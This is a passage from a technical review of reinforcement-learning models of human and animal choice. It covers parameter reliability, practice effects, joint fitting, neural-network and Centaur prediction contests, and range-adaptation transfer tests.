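| Yamamori and colleagues | Approach-avoidance | 57 | At least 10 days | Hierarchical, sessions joint | Learning rate for punishments −0.45; other measures 0.40 to 0.77 |

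The Yamamori figures for the model parameters are correlations estimated inside a joint model, so they are not directly comparable with the others. The samples are also small, and Mkrtchian and colleagues' 95% interval for reward sensitivity runs from 0.26 to 0.70, or from "poor" to "good" on Cicchetti's scale.

Even so, the figures are much lower than those for questionnaires. The same participants' personality scores had ICCs of 0.67 to 0.93 in the five-week study, and Guitart-Masip and colleagues' anxiety, depression and stress scores had ICCs of 0.75 to 0.93. Measures that don't come from models can also have low reliability. Simple accuracy had ICCs of 0.28 and 0.18 in Guitart-Masip and colleagues' two tasks, and average points per run in the game had an ICC of about 0.10. Measures of exploration are in the same range. Witte and colleagues found about 0.51 for directed exploration in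 both of their drifting bandits.

Neuser and colleagues also asked players how they felt before each run. Reward sensitivity (0.34) was no more stable than happiness (0.40) or sadness (0.41), so an analyst who estimates it from one run is measuring something about as changeable as mood.

Averaging over many runs would make the estimates more reliable. If the changes between runs were independent, averaging 8 runs (1,200 trials) would raise the ICC of reward sensitivity to 0.8, and averaging 14 runs (2,100 trials) would do the same for learning from wins. But the changes aren't independent, because players improve.

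### Practice changes the parameters

As players repeated Neuser and colleagues' game, their reward sensitivity rose, their learning rate for losses fell, and they earned more. The parameters became more reliable until about the seventh run, so a first session is a particularly poor guide to how someone usually plays. In *Reward‐specific learning parameters change across normative adolescent development*, young people repeated a gambling task about every nine months. The reliability of their learning parameters was only 0.11 to 0.48 over the first three sessions and improved later, although the participants were also growing up.

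Zorowitz, Karni and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, traced a large practice effect in this task to its design. The task measures a common bias: people find it easier to act for a reward and hold still to avoid a loss than to hold still for a reward and act to avoid a loss. Participants saw eight types of robot, 30 times each, and learned from points which types to repair by pressing a key and which to leave alone.

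On the first day, participants were right on 85% of trials. Three days later they were near perfect, and their fitted reward and punishment sensitivities had risen almost threefold. This rise is better explained by participants learning the structure of the task than by their caring three times as much about points. Each set of four robots contained one to repair and one to leave alone for each kind of outcome, so participants who learned about one robot could infer the correct response to its partner. Several participants' comments suggested that they had done this, and their responses became faster.

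Despite the rise, the ranking of people by reward sensitivity stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.90 between sessions. If three people go from 5, 10 and 15 to 15, 30 and 45, their order doesn't change, but the values from one day are wrong for the other. High reliability of this kind therefore doesn't show that people's values are stable.

In a second experiment, Zorowitz and colleagues used 24 robots, showed each one only 8 to 12 times, and no longer guaranteed that every robot had a partner. Accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower than in the first experiment, so participants were still learning for most of the session. The table gives each parameter's average rank correlation between sessions.

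| Parameter | Standard task | Redesigned task |
|---|---|---|
| Reward sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Punishment sensitivity | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Learning rate for rewards | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Learning rate for punishments | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Bias toward acting for reward | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Bias toward holding still to avoid loss | 0.47 | 0.69 |

The redesign reduced the practice effect on accuracy but didn't eliminate it, and the change in the learning rate for punishments was larger. The two experiments used different participants, and the second also changed the colors and timing, so removing the trick may not explain all of the improvement. Both experiments excluded about 30% of the people who did the first session, mostly for careless answers or chance-level performance, and reliability might be lower in a less selected group.

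Zorowitz and colleagues recommend giving participants a practice session before the first real measurement. This matters most for treatment studies. If a patient does the standard task before and three days after starting a drug, their reward sensitivity could triple even if the drug does nothing.

### Fitting sessions separately or jointly

Three earlier studies of the go/no-go task found much lower reliability, with correlations between 0.10 and about 0.50. Part of the difference probably comes from how Zorowitz and colleagues fitted the data. The simplest method is to fit each session separately and correlate the two sets of estimates, but error in the estimates lowers the correlation. If people's true values correlate at 0.70 between sessions, and true differences between people make up 75% of the variance of the estimates in each session, the estimates will correlate at about 0.70 ×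 0.75 = 0.53.

A joint model fits both sessions at once and estimates the correlation between the true values. Because it also models how noisy choices are, it can estimate how much of the mismatch comes from having too few trials. In this example, the joint estimate would be about 0.70. This is higher than the correlation between separate fits because it measures how stable a person's true values are, rather than how well one session's result predicts another's.

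In Mkrtchian and colleagues' study, joint fitting raised the reliability of the learning rate for rewards from 0.60 to 0.71, of reward sensitivity from 0.52 to 0.68, and of the learning rate for punishments from 0.63 to 0.85. The reliability of the lapse rate stayed near 0, but its interval ran from −0.65 to 0.68, so the data provide almost no evidence about whether lapsing is a stable habit.

In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) also fitted their data both ways. They retested 115 people on five tasks after two weeks and describe the reliability of the best-fitting models' parameters as good to excellent.

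Neuser and colleagues point out that the reliability estimate from separate fits is the relevant one for a clinician who tests a patient once. The estimate from a joint fit is relevant to a theorist who wants to know whether a trait exists. Correlating each person's two parameter estimates from a joint fit overstates reliability, because the model has already used each session to adjust the estimate for the other. Mkrtchian and colleagues avoided this by reporting the correlation estimated within the model.

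### Imprecise fits or real change?

If imprecise fits alone caused the low reliability, simulated people whose parameters never change should look equally unstable. *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters* simulated 100 such people doing each task twice, with the same number of trials as the real participants, and fitted their data in the same way.

| Parameter | Bandit, real people | Bandit, simulated | Reversal, real people | Reversal, simulated |
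|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate for wins | 0.22 | 0.62 | about 0 | 0.58 |
| Learning rate for losses | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Inverse temperature | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The learning rate for wins was hard to measure even in people whose learning never changed, but the other parameters were not, so imprecise measurement explains only part of the low reliability. Joint fitting supports this, because it didn't improve reliability in the bandit task and improved it only slightly in the reversal task. The study concluded that people's learning had really changed over the five weeks.

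That conclusion assumes that real people follow the model as exactly as the simulated ones do. According to the study, people may change their strategy instead of their learning rate. Mood seemed to explain a little of the change. In the bandit task, people who felt more stressed learned faster from losses, and happier people learned more slowly, but the analysis was exploratory and neither effect appeared in the reversal task.

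Another way to tell imprecision from change is to compare how parameters correlate between two halves of one session and between two separate sessions. Yamamori and colleagues found that all of their model parameters correlated at 0.61 or more between halves. Between sessions, however, the learning rate for punishments correlated at −0.45, so people who learned quickly from screams the first time tended to learn slowly the second time. An imprecise fit would push the correlation toward 0, not below it. Yamamori and colleagues suggest practice and changes in the scream's volume, which participants set themselves, as explanations.

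The same parameter had correlated with anxiety during the task in two samples of several hundred people, although the correlation did not hold with a different fitting method. A parameter can therefore show a replicated correlation across large groups without being a stable measure of any one person.

At least some individual differences are real. Mkrtchian and colleagues used each person's parameters from the first session to predict that person's choices two weeks later. The predictions were better than chance and better than those made with other people's parameters.

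### Do parameters carry over from one task to another?

Many models have parameters called learning rates and inverse temperatures. *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (2022) tested whether parameters with the same name measure the same thing by having the same people, including children and adolescents, do several learning tasks.

Parameters for exploration or decision noise, such as the inverse temperature, were the most consistent across tasks. People with noisier choices in one task tended to have noisier choices in another, and noise fell between the ages of 8 and 17. Most other parameters agreed poorly across tasks. Even for noise, agreement in two of the three pairs of tasks was significantly lower than in simulated people with the same parameter in both tasks. The simulation is needed as a benchmark because imprecise estimates can't agree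 perfectly across tasks even if the trait is identical.

Pike and colleagues found much the same in 548 adults, who did a four-armed bandit, an exploration task, a gambling task, a reward bias task and a task that offered points for mental effort. Parameters that should have measured similar things were mostly unrelated across tasks, except for some that resembled an inverse temperature. The parameters were recovered well in simulation, so imprecise fits probably don't explain the missing links. Only parameters from the bandit and effort tasks were related to symptoms, and the relations were weak.

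In *Decrease in decision noise from adolescence into adulthood*, sensitivity to positive feedback in a go/no-go task correlated at 0.47 with sensitivity to positive feedback in a reversal task, but at −0.30 with sensitivity to negative feedback in the reversal task. A parameter may therefore generalize across tasks for only one kind of outcome.

The inverse temperature probably carries over between tasks because it reflects anything that makes choices less consistent, including inattention, poor memory and misunderstood instructions, which are likely to affect a person in every task. When rewards have a fixed size, a fit can't distinguish inverse temperature from reward sensitivity, so agreement across tasks isn't evidence that some people generally care more about reward.

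### Noisy traits or adaptations to the task?

Researchers who read parameters as traits expect each person to have a typical learning rate that tasks measure imprecisely. The improvements from joint fitting support this view, as does the rise in reliability with practice. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* (2025) also supports it. The paper modeled the expectation that people bring to a task before any feedback. A single expectation for each person explained choices in both a task with gains and a task with losses, and its parameters had ICCs of about 0.65 to 0.75 between the first day and a follow-up. People's initial expectations may therefore carry over between tasks more than their learning rates do.

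Others interpret parameters as adaptations to the task. A low learning rate is best when payoffs are steady, because it averages out luck, and a higher one is best when they change. Suppose Ana uses a learning rate of 0.1 in a steady task and 0.5 in a changing one, while Ben uses 0.3 in both. Ben has the higher rate in the steady task and Ana in the changing one, even though both behave consistently. If many people were like Ana and others like Ben, learning rates could be perfectly reliable within each task yet correlate negatively across tasks, and the stable trait would be how much a person adjusts their learning rate.

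The existing studies can't show which of these interpretations is right, because their tasks differ in many ways, including the number of options, the kind of reward and the instructions. A better study would test the same people on several versions of one task that differ only in how fast the payoffs change, and repeat every version on several days after a practice session.

More trials make the estimates more precise. If parameters are stable traits measured with noise, the correlation between task versions should then rise toward the correlation between repeats of the same version. If they are adaptations to the task version, repeats should agree closely while versions continue to disagree, and each person's parameters should shift similarly from the steady to the changing version every day. If neither pattern appears, and repeats of the same version still disagree after thousands of trials,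 either people change from day to day or the model is wrong.

To test whether reward sensitivity reflects what someone wants, the study would also need to vary the stakes. If sensitivity does reflect this, it should rise when a win is worth more and stay the same when only the speed of change differs. If it also shifts with the speed of change, an analyst can't interpret it as a measure of desire without knowing which version of the task the person played.

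## Prediction contests: neural networks and foundation models against classical learning models

Repeated measurements may disagree because the learner model is wrong, and comparing it with rival learner models can't rule this out. A prediction contest is a broader test. Researchers train a flexible neural network to predict each choice from the choices and outcomes before it, then score the network and the learner model on the same held-out choices. The network has no built-in learned values or habits, so if it predicts better, the learner model is probably missing some structure in the behavior.

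### What the margin measures

Choices are partly random, so even the true model can't predict all of them. Suppose someone picks A at random on 70% of trials. The true model gives their actual choices a typical (geometric mean) probability of 54%, and no model can do better in the long run. A learning model that scores 54% on this person has reached that limit, while one that scores 60% on a less random person may be missing a lot. The neural network's score shows how much is predictable, so the gap between its score and the learning model's is more informative than either score alone.

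A tie between a neural network and a learner model doesn't prove the learner model right, because the network may have had too little data to predict well. A network trained on many people can also infer from someone's early choices what kind of chooser they are. If the learner model has one set of parameters for everyone, the network will predict better partly for this reason, even if everyone follows the same learning rule.

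*Disentangled behavioural representations* noted that recurrent networks often fit choices better than cognitive models but are hard to interpret. Later work has tried to keep their accuracy while making them easier to interpret.

### Networks with one to four units

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, used very small networks. The basic learner carries two numbers between trials, its learned values for A and B. A network with two units also carries two numbers, but it can update them in many more ways. Networks with one or two units have 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 for a typical learner model.

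They fitted a separate network to each animal and tested it on held-out blocks of trials. They compared the networks with more than 30 classical models, including value learners, planners and Bayesian learners.

| Task | Subjects | Network size that predicted well |
|---|---|---|
| Two options that reverse | 2 monkeys | 2 units |
| Two-stage task | 4 rats | 2 units |
| Two-stage task with reversing transitions | 17 mice | 4 units |
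| Three options that reverse | 1,010 people | 5 to 20 units |
| Four options with drifting payoffs | 918 people | 5 to 20 units |
| Original two-stage task | 1,961 people | 5 to 20 units |

The networks predicted choices better than every classical model that carried the same number of quantities between trials, though Ji-An and colleagues describe some of the improvements as numerically modest. To check that the networks weren't just fitting noise, the researchers simulated choices from value learners and Bayesian learners. The networks predicted these choices as well as the model that had generated them, but no better.

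The networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials per subject before they overtook the classical models, and the people had done only 150 to 200 each. Ji-An and colleagues therefore trained one large network on everyone's data, then trained a tiny network per person to copy the large network's choice probabilities for that person. In one mouse, this method cut the trials needed from 3,000 to 350. Each person's network also partly reflects other people's behavior as a result.

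A one-unit network is easy to interpret because its single number amounts to the log-odds of choosing A. Plotting how the log-odds change after each combination of choice and outcome shows the learning rule. In a value learner, misses push the log-odds toward 0, and a surprising win changes them a lot. In a Bayesian learner that assumes only one option is good at a time, a miss on A counts as a win on B, and a surprising win changes the log-odds little because the learner is already confident. One monkey's network looked more like the value learner, but its learning rate and its tendency to repeat choices both depended on how strongly it already preferred an option. None of the classical models had this dependence.

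A two-unit network fitted to a monkey's choices showed that after a miss, the value of the chosen option drifted toward the value of the other option instead of toward 0. Suppose A is worth 0.8, B is worth 0.3, and the monkey misses on A five times in a row, with a learning rate of 0.3 and β = 3. In the basic learner, A's value falls to 0.13, so the monkey picks A 38% of the time. With drift toward the other option, A's value falls only to 0.38, and the monkey picks A 56% of the time. With more misses on A, the monkey approaches indifference but never prefers B. A value learner with this drift predicted choices better than one with the usual kind of forgetting, and nearly as well as the network.

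In the two-stage task, several rats and mice were close to indifferent between the two first choices after a reward that followed a rare transition, whereas a model-free learner or a planner would prefer one of them. Animals that showed this effect more strongly tended to perform better (correlation of 0.62). In people, the network results suggest that a reward for one option sometimes lowers the value of the others.

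### Replacing one part of a value learner at a time

When a network predicts choices better than a classical model, the result doesn't show which part of the classical model is wrong. To find out, Eckstein and colleagues started with a value learner and replaced its parts with networks step by step. Their 862 participants played a four-option bandit with drifting payoffs of 1 to 100 points, in blocks of 150 trials. The team trained every model on 690 participants and tested it on 86 others. The percentages below come from each model's log-likelihood on those 86 people, and guessing would score 25%.

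| Model | What it can do | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Best value learner of 48 variants | Learning, forgetting and a tendency to repeat the last choice | 60.6% |
| Value learner with network updates | The same, with any formula for each update | 60.8% |
| Context model | Updates can also depend on the other options | 65.4% |
| Memory model | Updates can depend on a rich memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
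| Unrestricted recurrent network | Anything a recurrent network can learn | 68.3% |

In Eckstein and colleagues' data, allowing any update formula barely helped, and the network learned a rule close to the ordinary one. The shape of the update mattered much less than what the model could store in memory. *Data-driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* (LaFollette, Yuval and colleagues, 2025) is in some tension with this result, although the difference may come from the tasks.

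They conclude that no model with the value learner's architecture can match the network. However, the habit part of that architecture registers only the last choice, so it cannot represent a choice trace that builds up over many trials, and such traces matter a good deal in other bandit data. The context model can represent one because its habit part also receives its own earlier output. Some of the jump from 60.8% to 65.4% may therefore come from gradual perseveration rather than from comparing options.

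The memory model reproduced behavior that the value learner got backward. Suppose one person picks the same option twice and gets 40 points, then 60, while another gets 80, then 60. With a starting value of 50 and a learning rate of 0.5, the basic learner ends with a value of 52.5 for the first person and 62.5 for the second, so it predicts that the second person is more likely to pick the option again. In fact, participants were more likely to pick it again after 40 then 60, as if they expected a rise to continue.

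People also made longer runs of the same choice (6.9 on average) than the value learner with network updates (4.5), and they cycled through all four options about twice as often. The memory model's runs were about as long as people's, but it cycled through the options somewhat less often.

The memory model maps each reward onto a value along an S-shaped curve, without the prediction error that a value learner uses. The steepness of the curve depends on the memory, which tracks both the last few rewards and the long-run average. The same 70 points can therefore produce quite different values at different times, and the effect of an unusual run of rewards can last for several dozen trials. The steepness also predicted response times, which Eckstein and colleagues had not used to fit the model.

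They acknowledge that a single model for everyone may predict better partly because it captures differences between people. Their additional analyses suggest that this doesn't explain the main result, though it may contribute.

### Making a network pay for its memory

Miller, Eckstein and colleagues, in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs* (2023), took another approach to readability. Their network has five memory variables, each with its own small network to update it. Every variable and every input to an update passes through a noisy channel, and the network pays for the information it sends. If a channel sends a signal μ with noise of standard deviation σ, the cost is:

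cost = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A channel that sends pure noise (μ = 0, σ = 1) has no penalty, while one that sends a signal of 1 with noise of 0.1 has a penalty of about 2.3 per trial. Researchers multiply this penalty by a small weight. At a weight of 0.001, such a variable has to improve the log-likelihood by at least 2.3 per 1,000 trials to offset its penalty, so training tends to shut down variables that add little to the network's predictions.

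Miller and colleagues tested the method on 500,000 simulated choices by a basic learner with α = 0.3 and β = 3. The network kept two of its five variables. These two closely followed the learned values of the two options, and each changed only after its own option was chosen. When the simulated learner instead tracked an overall reward average and a policy, the network recovered that structure. This is a demanding recovery test because the network was not given the rule in advance, but 500,000 choices is far more than any person makes in an experiment.

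On data from real rats in a two-armed bandit task, the network predicted about as well as both the best handmade model and an unrestricted network. A classical model can match a neural network, at least when researchers have worked on one task and one large data set for years. In Liu, Geadah and Pillow's mouse data, a small recurrent network also only matched REINFORCE with a free baseline.

According to Liu (2024), a forgetting value learner only partly explains the choices of monkeys playing a game against an opponent. Their choices depend on several past choices, but show an abrupt drop in the influence of the most recent trial.

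### Learning rules written by a language model

Researchers still have to translate a readable network into a formula. In *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) skipped that step by having a language model write learning rules as short computer programs. They adapted FunSearch, a method in which a language model proposes programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. They scored each program by how well it accounted for recorded choices.

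Castro and colleagues used data from three species doing a classic reward-learning task, and the programs outperformed the best existing cognitive model for each species. The group's earlier conference abstract, *Automated discovery of interpretable cognitive programs underlying reward-guided behavior* (2025), claims only that the programs matched or beat the best value learner on rat data.

Searching through many programs can make the winner look better than it is. If 1,000 programs are equally good and chance moves each one's score by about 3 units of log-likelihood, the best score will be about 10 units above average. The winning program therefore needs a final test on choices not used in the search.

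Even a model that wins a fair contest may not be the only good account. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) compares two methods for finding such models, DisCo and GeCCo, on the same data. For a planning task, DisCo kept the mixture of planning and model-free learning and added a rule that lowers the value of the last first-stage choice after a miss. GeCCo dropped the planning weight and had no such rule. Only DisCo's model would therefore give an estimate of how much people plan.

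The two methods agreed more closely on a learning task. Both replaced separate learning rates for good and bad surprises with a single rate and added forgetting, though DisCo applied forgetting only to unchosen options and GeCCo applied it to all of them. These changes fit the evidence that separate learning rates often mimic the effects of some other process.

### Centaur

The networks and programs so far each describe one task. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained one model, Centaur, to predict choices in any experiment that can be written out in words. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into a text collection called Psych-101, which covers 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. The experiments include bandits, the horizon task and the two-step task. Each transcript contains the instructions and then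 one participant's whole session, trial by trial.

Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta. Binz and colleagues left Llama's original parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added ones, amounting to 0.15% of the total. They trained the model to predict only the words that recorded a participant's response, not the instructions.

Centaur was tested on the 10% of participants left out of its training data, and then on experiments that were also left out. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood per response, where lower is better, and the typical probability each score implies for the participant's actual response.

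| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Classical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 (64%) | 0.58 (56%) | 0.56 (57%) |
| Two-step task with the magic carpet story | 0.51 (60%) | 0.63 (53%) | 0.61 (54%) |
| Bandit with three options | 0.42 (66%) | 0.62 (54%) | 0.98 (38%) |
| Logical reasoning questions | 1.65 (19%) | 1.92 (15%) | none |

On new participants, Centaur beat the classical models in all but one experiment. The logical reasoning result is hard to interpret because there is no classical model to compare it with. The questions come from the law school admission test, which offers five answers per question. If every response was a choice among five, random guessing would have predicted the responses about as well as Centaur did.

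The classical models were also at a disadvantage. Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the training participants and used it to predict everyone else, whereas Centaur uses a participant's earlier choices to predict the next one. Suppose half of the participants pick the better option 95% of the time and the other half 60%. A model with one setting for everyone predicts 77.5% for each person, and its average negative log-likelihood is 0.53 per choice. A model with the right setting for each group gets 0.44. The difference of about 0.10 is roughly three-quarters the size of Centaur's average advantage of 0.13, even though the two models in the example describe choice in the same way.

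The classical models were at a greater disadvantage in the new experiments. For the magic carpet story, the classical model's parameters came from people who had played a spaceship version, and planning weights can differ a lot between groups given different instructions. For the three-option bandit, the parameters came from the two-option horizon task. The classical model scored 38% on the bandit, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. This shows that those parameters transferred badly, but a value learner might still be able to describe the task. A fairer test would be to fit the classical model to each participant's early trials, with the group as a prior, and score both models on the later ones.

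### Does Centaur use the task or only the past choices?

Several critics argue that Centaur makes little use of the experiment when it predicts choices. *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* describes tests that removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with misleading ones. Centaur still generally predicted better than the classical models, although a person given the same input could not have done the task.

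*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reaches a similar conclusion from different tests. Centaur beat the classical models even with no task in the input, but in other tasks it did worse than those models when the choice history was missing. The paper attributes much of Centaur's advantage to regularities in the order of people's choices.

Such regularities can be very informative. If someone repeats their last choice on 85% of trials, a model that uses only this fact scores 0.42 without any reward data. In a bandit, the repetition may itself come from reward, because people stay with an option that rewards them. Past choices then carry much of the information in the outcomes, so a model can predict well without capturing why the person stays.

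These results also weaken the magic carpet test as evidence that Centaur can apply what it learned to a new description. If Centaur would have predicted nearly as well without the test's unfamiliar story, its success is weaker evidence that it understood the story.

Some of Binz and colleagues' results suggest that Centaur doesn't rely on past choices alone. When it played the horizon task with its own choices fed back to it, it earned 54.1 points on average, against 52.8 for people. A model that only repeated its own choices would probably not find the better machine as often as people do. Centaur also showed a similar level of directed exploration to people. In the two-step task, its simulated players ranged from pure planners to pure model-free learners, as people do. Centaur therefore responds to payoffs in at least some familiar tasks, even if much of its lead in prediction comes from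 something else.

*Centaur: A model without a theory* praises Psych-101 as a resource but says that Centaur has not faced severe tests and behaves implausibly under simple manipulations because it lacks basic human limits. Jeffery Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Binz and colleagues had reported that the uncertainty in Centaur's predictions closely tracked people's response times, but a model can be uncertain on the trials where people are slow and still remember far more than a person.

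These objections matter most when researchers use Centaur in place of participants. Musslick (2025) compares a reliable simulator of participants to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, because such a simulator would let researchers test hypotheses and designs quickly. But an experimenter testing whether a new instruction changes people's behavior needs a simulator that responds to instructions as people do.

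### Using a network to repair a simpler model

A network whose workings are unclear can still show where a simpler model fails. Binz and colleagues demonstrate this with an experiment where people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. They first asked DeepSeek-R1, another language model, to explain the choices in words. Its proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more good ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert.

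Written as a formula, this strategy scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, and Centaur scored 72.5. Binz and colleagues looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In all of these choices, people picked the product with fewer good ratings because a better expert liked it. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two heuristics, and the new model scored 71.7, slightly better than Centaur.

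They conclude that people combine heuristics instead of adding up the ratings with a weight for each expert. The formula doesn't support that distinction, because a mixture of the two heuristics is itself a weighted sum of the ratings. One heuristic weights the four experts 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and the other weights them all at 1, so an even mixture gives weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. The new model predicts better than the original weighted sum, whose weights were fixed at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, but it has the same form with one adjustable number. The network helped find a better description of the choices, but it didn't show which mental process produced them.

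### What better prediction adds to value inference

Value inference needs a quantity that represents what someone wants, and a network that predicts choices may not contain one. A one-unit network stores only the log-odds of the next choice. Suppose two rats both have log-odds of 0.9 in favor of the left port. One has learned that the left port pays better, with a value difference of 0.3 and β = 3. The other has no preference between the rewards but has a strong habit of going left. The network stores 0.9 for both. If the two rats' log-odds changed in the same way after each trial, the network could predict both rats' choice probabilities exactly, but we couldn't use it to tell which rat would stop going left once it had drunk enough.

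Models with separate parts for reward and habit, such as Eckstein and colleagues' memory model, do better in this respect. But that model's values depend on the recent past, and it is unclear whether a steeper response to points means that a person wants points more, has become surer of which option is best, or has switched strategy. The study's participants received a flat hourly rate with no bonus for points, so even if their sensitivity to points were stable, we could infer little from it about how much they care about money.

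A contest is more useful for checking whether the learner model is missing something. If a network predicts much better, as in Eckstein and colleagues' data, a fitted learning rate or reward sensitivity partly reflects whatever the learner model left out. An analyst should improve the model before treating its parameters as facts about the person. A tie removes one reason for doubt, but even a perfect model has ambiguities, such as the trade-off between reward sensitivity and inverse temperature. A model that predicts better can also recover a goal less accurately, as happened in the simulated mazes.

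Most of these contests score choices made for the same kind of reward as in the training data. A devaluation test would be more informative. Researchers could fit each model to the choices of thirsty rats, then score it, without retraining it, on the same rats' choices after they had drunk their fill. If a model represented the value of water separately from habit, researchers could lower that value and the model could predict which choices would become less frequent. They could not do this with a network that used only the order of past choices, because it would have no parameter for the value of water.

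## Tests against known rewards: can a fitted learner recover what people value?

A prediction contest shows how well a model predicts choices, but not whether its learned values match what the options are worth to the person. Bandit tasks allow a partial check, because the experimenter decides what each option pays. People first learn about options in fixed pairs, then take a transfer test in which they choose between options from different pairs, usually without feedback. If they learned what each option pays, they should pick the one that paid more, even in new pairs.

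### Options learned in pairs and recombined

Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018), in *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, had 60 people learn four pairs of symbols. In each pair, one symbol led to the better outcome 75% of the time and the other 25%. The better outcome was winning €1 in one pair, winning 10 cents in another, and avoiding a loss of €1 and of 10 cents in the other two, respectively. In a transfer test, participants then saw every symbol paired with every other and were asked to pick the one with the higher value.

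The better symbol of the 10-cent pair paid 7.5 cents per choice on average, and the worse symbol of the €1 pair paid 25 cents. Participants chose the 7.5-cent symbol on 71% of the test trials in which it appeared and the 25-cent symbol on only 41%. They also preferred the 7.5-cent symbol when the two were paired directly. Participants preferred a symbol that lost 10 cents a quarter of the time to one that won 10 cents a quarter of the time. The choice rates were apparently 56% and 42%, although the paper prints these figures in the reverse of the order its wording implies.

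*Two sides of the same coin* (Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri, 2021) reports a larger version with 800 people in eight variants. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) describes and reanalyzes its data. Two pairs of options paid 10 points or nothing and two paid 1 point or nothing, with the same 75% and 25% chances. The most revealing test compared an option worth 2.5 points on average, the worse of its original pair, with one worth 0.75 points, the better of its pair. Participants chose the 2.5-point option 42% of the time, significantly less than half. The standard deviation across individuals was 30 percentage points, so many people did favor the option that paid more.

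The effect isn't specific to one laboratory. Gold and colleagues collected data from 75 people, 47 of whom had schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder. In the winning pairs, the worse option won only 10% or 20% of the time but never lost. In the losing pairs, the better option lost 10% or 20% of the time and never won. When participants had to choose between these two kinds of option, they picked the one that could win in only 40% of their choices.

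### Rescaling each outcome to its pair

The range-adaptation model explains these reversals by assuming that people rescale each outcome before learning from it:

rescaled reward = (r − lowest outcome in the pair) / (highest outcome − lowest outcome)

Rescaling turns a win of 10 points and a win of 1 point both into 1, and a miss into 0. In a losing pair, avoiding the loss becomes 1. The rest of the model is the basic learner. Bavard and colleagues found that a hybrid of rescaled and raw rewards described their participants better than either alone. The hybrid gives the rescaled reward a weight of ω and the raw reward a weight of 1 − ω. Molinaro and Collins estimated an average ω of 0.56 in the 2021 data. The table applies this weight to the four kinds of option, after dividing the points by 10.

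| Option | Average payoff in points | Learned value, raw payoffs | Learned value, full rescaling | Learned value, ω = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins 10 points, 75% of the time | 7.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Wins 10 points, 25% of the time | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wins 1 point, 75% of the time | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Wins 1 point, 25% of the time | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

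With the mixture, the 0.75-point option is worth more than the 2.5-point one, as it was for most participants. This reversal requires only moderate rescaling, with ω above about 0.26. The 7.5-point option is still worth more than the 0.75-point one, whereas full rescaling would make people indifferent between them.

People who quickly abandon an option may never see it give a reward, which could also make the 2.5-point option look bad. But some variants of the 2021 task showed how many points the unchosen option would have given, and in those variants the weight on the rescaled reward was higher (0.60 against 0.53). The weight was also higher when participants saw each pair in a separate block instead of mixed with the others. Better information about which option was best therefore seems to have made later choices less accurate.

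According to LNC2, the Paris laboratory where Palminteri works, treating outcomes as just wins or losses lets people decide better and faster, which makes up for the errors they make if the options later appear in new combinations. The 2018 results fit this explanation, since participants learned the losing pairs as well as the winning ones, and the 10-cent pairs only somewhat less well than the €1 pairs.

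The rescaling is barely detectable in ordinary learning data. Bavard and colleagues fitted five models separately to the learning trials and the transfer test. The table gives the average Bayesian information criterion per participant, where lower is better.

| Model | Learning trials | Transfer test |
|---|---|---|
| Raw payoffs | 187.2 | 122.4 |
| Full rescaling | 187.9 | 126.0 |
| Mixture of the two | 180.5 | 106.9 |
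| Raw payoffs, with €1 counting for less than ten times 10 cents | 180.2 | 117.9 |
| Rescaling at the moment of choice, not of learning | 188.5 | 134.2 |

On the learning trials, the mixture did no better than a model in which large sums count for less than face value. The two models differed only on the transfer test, by 11 points per person. Most of the bandit studies described earlier have no transfer test, so their fits can't show whether participants learned the payoffs or only how the payoffs ranked within each pair.

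Researchers still disagree about the exact form of the rescaling. Divisive normalization, a rival to range adaptation, divides each outcome by the sum of the outcomes on offer, so 86 becomes 0.86 beside an outcome of 14, but 0.57 if a third option paying 50 is added. Range adaptation rescales the 86 to 1 in both cases. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* used this difference to test the two theories in experiments with pairs and triplets of options. People's choices were incompatible with divisive normalization and fitted a version of range adaptation that pushes middling outcomes toward the bottom of the scale.

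### Rewarding oneself for reaching a goal

Molinaro and Collins propose a different explanation. In their model, people care about the points, but they also give themselves a reward of 1 for picking the best available option and 0 otherwise. The learner's reward is ω times this internal reward plus (1 − ω) times the points.

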